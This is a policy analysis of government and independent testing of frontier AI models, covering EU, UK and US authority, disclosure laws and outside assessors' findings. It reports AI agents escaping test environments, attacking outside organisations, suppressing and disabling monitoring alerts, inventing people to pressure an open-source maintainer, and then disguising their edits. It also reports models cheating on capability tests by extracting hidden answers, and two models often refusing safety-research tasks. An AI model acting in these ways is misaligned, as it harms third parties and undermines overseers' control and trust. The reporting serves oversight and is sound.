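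## The case for testing by public authorities

Under California's plan, licensed private firms would have tested AI models and given the results to the state. A government could instead do the testing itself. The European Union has had the legal power to do this since August 2026, while the British and American governments test models that developers agree to show them.

Supporters argue that only a public body can force a company to open up its model, use secret knowledge about weapons, answer to voters and stop a release. Private firms can do some of this if the law empowers them. The Illinois law gives auditors a right of access, and in Europe private certifiers must approve many medical devices before sale. But their power still comes from the state, which supervises them and punishes companies that ignore them. A developer that invites an evaluator voluntarily can usually shut it out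 later without breaking any law.

Governments' access to classified information is a strong reason for them to test for some dangers, but a weak one for others. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues explain in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that tests for weapons risks can require classified data, which private firms find difficult to work with on a large scale. Firms cannot access the most sensitive material at all. But much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, because a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory methods.

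Thurnherr and colleagues argue that developers, and the evaluators who depend on them, have incentives other than preventing harm, so public bodies, which answer to voters, should do more where the danger is greatest. They cite a study of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that public bodies, or private firms they appoint, tend to be more involved when risks are high and the information is sensitive. This finding is evidence of what governments do, but it doesn't show that their tests are better. The same study also warns that too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient.

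### How the EU can test a model

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Suppose the outside evaluator's 70 percent result made the Office worry about Larkspur's hacking model.

The office would probably start by talking to Larkspur, since European Commission guidance calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice". If that didn't settle the matter, Article 91 of the Act would let the Commission demand documents and other information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Larkspur would send its test records, which show that the model had one attempt at each exercise.

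The office could then test the model itself. The law, set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows this on two grounds. The office may check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, and Larkspur's single attempts would be a good reason to find it insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

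Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model, and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, also lets the European Commission ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and everything the company's own employees can use. Larkspur couldn't impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation, and it might have to switch off logging so that it couldn't see what the testers tried.

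The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. Larkspur could object to an expert, but its objection alone would end the appointment only if Larkspur "manifestly and unequivocally" proved that the expert didn't meet the legal criteria.

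Suppose the experts also get 70 percent. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask Larkspur to comply with its duties, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce the risk only if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. These are formally requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one, breaching its other duties under the Act, withholding information or refusing access to a model.

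The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

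If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs a "prima facie finding", meaning that on first examination the evidence points to a breach of the Act. Danger alone isn't enough, but developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Larkspur could follow its own poor rule perfectly and still violate that duty, a possibility SB 53 mostly leaves out.

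Larkspur can release a model without the AI Office's approval, so the office has to notice a problem and find legal grounds before it can intervene.

### What the AI Office has done so far

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May, OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company.

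The Commission's powers began to apply on August 2, and it used Article 91 within the month. Mondaq dates the first requests to August 29, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies had already received them. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. Another covered copyright and training data, which have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the total is a poor measure of how many companies the office was examining for safety.

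The requests followed several incidents that summer. The attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's software escaped from a test environment. Three Anthropic models had also broken into the systems of three organizations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews article, says the office had already received documents volunteered by the two companies and judged them insufficient.

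By early November all the companies had replied to the safety questions, and the office was analyzing the answers. On November 6 it sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said officials had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own AI agents were doing.

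If she is right, the office may need to do more than request information. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, but someone inspecting its logs might find it. Virkkunen described information requests as the first step and said investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She didn't announce a test of any model under Article 92.

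The office may also lack authority over the incidents that worry it most. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape isn't obviously a test of that kind. The Commission has a stronger case if the model was already on the market.

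### Britain and the United States test by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power to demand a model, so it tests what developers agree to provide. It publishes some findings and shares others privately with the developer. The developer may release the model even if the institute objects.

The institute has gained access despite this weak legal position. In May 2026 it was the only public body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly, The Decoder reports. Anthropic had reason to cooperate with a team that could give it useful findings. But the company chose whom to admit, and a developer with more to hide could refuse access.

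The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that under President Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the center and follow federal guidelines on testing and transparency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the center access to major new models before and after release. These commitments were voluntary and gave the center no power to delay a release.

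Outsiders can learn little about what the center now finds. By August 2026 it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. On August 3 the White House announced that it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't disclose the text, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests cover models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders couldn't check what would count as a bad result.

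The center has continued other work, including a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the company Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions cover knowledge that a chemist could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question had a possible harmful use. Scale says it keeps the questions private because models learn tests that circulate widely, but private evaluators can do this without a government's involvement.

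| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | AI Act | Agreement with the developer | Agreement with the developer |
| If a developer refuses access | Commission may impose a fine | No penalty | No penalty |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, on legal grounds | No | No |
| Publication of model tests | No test announced by early November 2026 | Some | Had stopped by August 2026 |

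The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make testing compulsory in the United States, but it has not become law. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply material such as code and weights on request. The penalty for releasing a model without taking part would be at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests. Larkspur could submit its model, get a terrible result and still lawfully release it, unless Congress later added a power to refuse.

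### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei's essay, like many arguments for government testing, compares AI models with airplanes. In the United States, an airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets published standards. For example, everyone aboard a full airliner must be able to get out within 90 seconds using no more than half of the emergency exits. The agency can refuse to certify a design that falls short, must approve later changes to a certified design, and can ground aircraft already in service.

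AI testers have no comparable standards. CDT notes that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise, and that assessors struggle to predict how people will use a system. An engineer can explain why 90 seconds matters in a cabin fire, but nobody has established how much more likely a serious cyberattack becomes when a model solves 70 percent of Larkspur's exercises instead of 38 percent. An authority with the power to refuse approval would have to pick a pass mark with little evidence, and a company it turned down could reasonably call the choice arbitrary.

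The British and American testers also cannot block a model's release. The European Commission can restrict a model, but it must find grounds to do so, and the developer is otherwise free to release it. In aviation, the burden is on the manufacturer, which must prove its design safe before anyone uses the aircraft.

Supporters can reply that governments didn't wait for mature science before regulating aviation either. The United States began certifying aircraft designs in 1927, and regulators developed many of today's standards after accidents. An AI authority could likewise begin with a few crude rules, such as refusing any model that reliably breaks into a realistic company network without help, and improve them each year. This is a fair answer to the demand for perfect tests. But early air crashes killed a handful of people each, and a government that hopes to prevent the first AI catastrophe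 can't rely on learning from catastrophes to develop its standards.

Aviation also shows that a government certifier may still depend on the manufacturer. The FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' employees, and it certified the Boeing 737 MAX under that system.

Car safety is in some ways a closer comparison. American manufacturers certify their own cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards, according to ABC News. Manufacturers don't need its permission to sell a new car, but it can order a recall. The EU's powers over AI are more like this than like aircraft certification. But a defective car usually injures a few people at a time, and the owner can bring it back. If a developer publishes an AI model's weights and thousands of people download them, a recall can't retrieve the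 copies.

### Whether governments can do the job

Testing frontier models takes scarce specialists and a lot of money. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 AI Office staff work on AI safety. The American center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At the prices Brundage and colleagues expect, the American center's budget would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits.

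A government could fund public testing fairly easily. New York already makes large developers share the cost of the office that supervises them, and even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more funding. Building expertise is harder. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build skills in new fields, while private companies often attract the specialists. The EU can appoint outside experts, which helps, but this brings back some of the dependence on private assessors that public testing was supposed to avoid.

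Developers may also move faster than an authority. Three months after gaining its powers, the AI Office was still reading answers to its first questions, and a developer can release several models in that time. Consulting the Board, requesting access, appointing experts and hearing the company's reply would take longer still. The Commission can shorten this by keeping a list of experts ready and using its emergency power, but neither would help much if officials didn't know which model to worry about. The British experience suggests combining routine testing by agreement before release with legal compulsion for developers who refuse. The AI Office will also need somewhere to run its tests, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments.

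Political pressure is a more serious problem because it can turn the main advantage of public testing into a weakness. ABC News cites two unnamed former officials who say the White House recently asked the American center to report to it informally. The center's director had lost his job in April within days of his appointment, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute now runs it temporarily. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

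Voters can't hold an administration responsible for test results they never see, so a government testing center that has stopped publishing loses much of its claim to democratic accountability. Congress could require the center to publish its results, with redactions for real secrets, and protect its director from dismissal without cause. A private evaluator with its own funding and freedom to publish may be more independent of politics than the center is now, though it would still need a developer's permission or a statute to see an unreleased model.

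Public testing also concentrates power. Officials who can inspect a model's weights and keep it off the market could favor domestic companies or punish a developer that offended the government. They might also learn hacking techniques that their intelligence services would like to use. The European Commission can have a developer switch off its logs, which protects the secrecy of the tests but removes a record of what officials did with the model.

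The European rules give companies some protection against abuse. Officials must explain why they want access, and a company can see much of the evidence against it and contest a fine in court. Anthropic's option of barring the agency from acting on its own risk assessment would make political abuse harder, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of public testing. A better compromise might let the agency impose a short suspension based on its own findings and require court approval for a longer one.

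## Do published disclosures let outsiders check a developer?

Public authorities have tested only some frontier models and don't always publish their findings, so most outsiders still depend on what developers publish. Outsiders want to know what a company promised, whether it kept the promise, and whether it judged the risks correctly. The evidence so far suggests that published documents record promises well, but that outsiders can rarely use them to check a test result or find out what a company did.

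### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023 a group of academics has graded AI companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author, also worked on the California report. "Foundation model" is a broader term than "frontier model" and includes, for example, image generators.

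The index has 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. The rest concern the model itself and what happens after its release. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices. The team gathered the information itself for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. It had some help from AI agents and checked their findings by hand.

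The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Where the information came from |
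|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, the team's own research on six |

The two years aren't fully comparable, so the drop from 58 may overstate any retreat. Stanford's HAI institute notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and the mix of companies also changed. Among companies in both editions, Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. The new indicators could easily explain a 2-point drop, but probably not a 37-point one.

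Some companies clearly became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon this emitted, but by 2025 it no longer did.

The index doesn't measure safety. Midjourney ties with xAI for last place, though an image generator is unlikely to cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't, so the scores partly reflect the effort companies put into reporting. The 2025 edition came out a month before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has improved disclosure.

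### Test results without the methods

Wan and colleagues' most useful finding for catastrophic risk is that companies tend to disclose the results of many safety tests but describe their methods in too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Only some companies let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

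Because of these two omissions, a reader of Larkspur's system card can't tell whether its 38 percent figure is too high or too low. The model had only one attempt at each exercise, which made the figure too low. But if it had seen solutions to some exercises during training, the figure could also overstate how well it would do against an unfamiliar network.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the models' effect on the economy. Secrecy about compute makes it harder to check compliance with the frontier laws, which apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Someone who suspects that a company has wrongly treated a model as exempt would need to know the model's training compute.

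Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted theirs, according to Sokhansanj, but xAI sued to block the law. It argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by exposing trade secrets and the First by compelling speech. The case has reached a federal appeals court, where a free-speech group filed a brief in July supporting the law (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

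Sokhansanj warns that developers could use the same constitutional arguments against later transparency laws. The trade-secret argument would probably be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets, but the free-speech argument could still apply.

### A disputed breach in the first year of SB 53

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, according to the Midas Project, the model had reached the high-risk threshold but OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

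OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work autonomously over long periods.

Disclosure let a group with no access to OpenAI compare two public documents and point to an apparent contradiction. But the documents couldn't settle whether OpenAI had complied, as its own reading implies, or, on the Midas Project's reading, had explained away a promise in the report that should have shown how it kept that promise. According to Fortune, the state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the complaint didn't immediately produce an official answer.

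Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project stressed that SB 53 sets a low standard, and that a company should at least be able to follow a safety plan it chose itself. A numerical threshold like Larkspur's would leave less room for such disputes. The Carnegie report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, it said the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might benefit if stricter rules held back its competitors.

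### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer can also change its framework before breaking it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organization. GovAI says company policies of this kind served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

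Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, without that promise. The company explained that developers hadn't reached the consensus on risk that it had hoped for. It argued that if it paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reports. Anthropic also cited the lack of regulation, according to Firstpost.

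The argument is reasonable up to a point, since one company's pause might only let a less careful one take the lead. But competition was always likely to be fierce by the time models became dangerous enough to trigger a pause, so people who relied on the promise could have foreseen in 2023 why they would lose it.

Outsiders could see much of this because they had the old text, the new text and the company's reasons, and news outlets reported the change within a day or so. Anthropic keeps a public list of every version. For most revisions it also provides a redline, a copy that marks each change, but it lists none for version 3.0, which removed the promise, so readers had to compare the two texts themselves. They also had to keep checking, because Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8.

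Nobody outside Anthropic could prevent the change, though. The company calls the policy voluntary, so breaking it wouldn't necessarily violate SB 53. If the promise had been part of the framework that SB 53 requires, Anthropic would have had to keep it while it remained in force. But the company could still have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days, and the state has no power to reject the justification.

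Larkspur could use the same freedom just before a release. If its next model solved 60 percent of the hacking exercises, Larkspur could raise its limit above that and release the model the following day. On a plain reading of SB 53, it could wait almost a month to announce the new limit, although leaving the old framework on its website in the meantime might count as misleading the public. A stricter law could apply looser limits only to models that a company hadn't yet begun to train, which would make it harder for the company to rewrite a rule because of a result it didn't like.

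In return, Version 3.0 added sections on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, including rules for publishing, redacting and externally reviewing the reports. Governments gathering evidence for later laws might find better risk reports more useful than an untested promise, though anyone who expected the promise to stop a dangerous model would probably disagree.

### What California learned by asking

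In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

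The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both decades older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

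According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says it still lacks details of most of these incidents, and that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that gave only high-level descriptions. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

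If the state is right about the subpoenas, voluntary documents probably won't reveal more. The allegations are still unproven, and 80 losses of control could range from an agent visiting a forbidden web page to one breaking into a company. But outsiders can't tell how serious the incidents were without the details the state is asking for.

OpenAI's own publications have also given the state Attorney General useful evidence. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research OpenAI published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other companies may conclude that candid research is a legal risk. SB 53 penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't generally require companies to publish research like this.

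### Who reads the documents

Few customers will compare several versions of a safety policy, but supporters of disclosure say customers don't have to, because researchers, journalists, employees and investors can read the documents and pass on what matters. The Midas Project did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, and reporters did it with Anthropic's promise to pause.

Business customers may also push developers to disclose more. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average about five times as many points as the other nine on the indicators about data, computing and other inputs. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions before they buy. But four companies are a small sample, and for many of the topics companies disclose least about, Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to bring improvement.

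In August a coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. A letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) links to reports by Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware, and cites Hugging Face's interim technical report, which counted more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agent. OpenAI had itself announced the incident, but the states also used information from the victim and the press. If the agent had attacked a company with weaker security staff, such a detailed account might not have existed.

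Secondhand accounts can also be wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but California's complaint describes models that should have stayed in OpenAI's research environment. The difference matters legally because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model.

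Employees can disclose what the published documents leave out, but only if they have noticed the problem and are willing to report it. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission could test companies' public claims more thoroughly than most readers can. On September 30 it confirmed a broad inquiry into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)). In October it sent both companies subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing a source who spoke to Axios, that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing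 materials.

With both sets of documents, investigators could compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. For example, if Larkspur had advertised that it monitored all of its model's work, its internal logs would show that it monitored only four fifths. The agency could base its case on the public claim, but it would need the internal logs to prove the claim false.

As of October 1, the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violations (Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. California's lawsuit might reveal more sooner. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told her that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a "fuller accounting" of what happened. But she adds that court cases provide this visibility only if the parties don't settle before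 trial.

This record supports requiring companies to publish their promises, since the Midas Project, reporters and the Attorney General all used public documents. It gives much less support to relying on publication alone, because the Attorney General had to demand private records and says he still hasn't received enough of them. Legislators could fix part of the problem by requiring companies to publish more about their tests, such as how many attempts a model had and whether it had seen the answers in training. Those details would rarely help an attacker, and they would help readers of Larkspur's system card interpret the 38 percent figure.

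## Do outside assessors find what developers miss, and can they keep pace?

Unlike someone who only reads a system card, an outside assessor with access to the model can rerun the tests the card describes and try situations the developer never thought of. In 2026, outside assessors found dangerous behavior this way that no one had expected from a developer's own tests. But one of them lost control of a test, and another couldn't settle on a usable measurement of a model's abilities.

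### Tests on the live internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made one of its most important discoveries of the year by accident. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent has to break into. It tested seven models in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. To measure the most the models could do, AISI let them use the open internet to download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

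In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

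Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI says it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

Agents went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. However, agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

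Both developers already had reason to worry, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month and Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations. In the cases Anthropic reviewed, however, the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so an innocent mistake is less likely, though AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

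Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discovered AISI's incident on its own. OpenAI (2026) says AISI told it on August 3, six days after AISI stopped the runs. Anthropic had used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for similar incidents, but that review didn't cover AISI's runs.

The programmer Simon Willison found the incident "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had given the agents open internet access and removed the filters. AISI accepts part of this criticism. It hadn't reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then contained the activity within about an hour, but the agents had been misbehaving over three days.

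### A test built from the accident

AISI then built a test for the same behavior and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September. Each run simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on. Other language models simulated everything Astra tried to reach, so it couldn't harm anyone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outside software in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

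AISI published further results on September 28. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate is much higher than the 12 percent in the system card. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the two figures may come from different sets of runs.

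The comparison with Sol is the most useful part because its result was the opposite of what OpenAI found in its own tests. OpenAI had announced that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a tempting but forbidden system during a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a barrier or warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
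| Follows improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Completes a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both sets of results could be right, because a model may learn to leave forbidden systems near its task alone and still treat a distant open-source project as a legitimate route. OpenAI had warned that a zero on its hacking test didn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. It also knew that Astra sometimes overreached in ordinary work. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehavior by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. But a reader of these results would hardly have expected Astra to attack outside software several times as often as Sol.

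Astra was more careful than the older models in that it often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI released Astra with the first of these findings in the system card. AISI had tested the model without the filters that OpenAI adds to the public version to block such attacks. The finding therefore gives reason to doubt Astra's judgment, but it doesn't show that customers could easily see the same attacks.

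### What OpenAI's own staff found

OpenAI's staff found more hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra than Irregular, one of its outside testers, did. Irregular, a private security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

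OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both with strong defenses. They supervised Astra without giving it any ideas and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once. In 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser, which the experts then realized lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the top level on its own scale.

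Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "fully hardened", so the results don't necessarily conflict. Still, someone who had only Irregular's report might have thought Astra less dangerous than OpenAI did. This fits Buck's suspicion that developers will have to supply most of the facts when the risks are greatest.

Some outside tests find little wrong. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused tasks. AISI later ran similar tests on Astra and also found no sabotage. Such results are worth publishing, but they cover only the situations the testers tried.

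### A measurement that failed

METR tries to measure a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete with a 50% chance of success, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates from the same data, depending on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
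|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

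Each way of scoring has a problem. Suppose Sol steals the answer to a task that would take a programmer 20 hours. If METR counts this as a failure, it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly. If METR counts it as a success, Sol gets credit for a skill it never showed. Discarding the attempt seems fairer, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper limit then rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

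METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement. If a law had banned models with a horizon of more than 40 hours, for example, Sol would have passed or failed depending on a scoring choice that competent people could disagree about.

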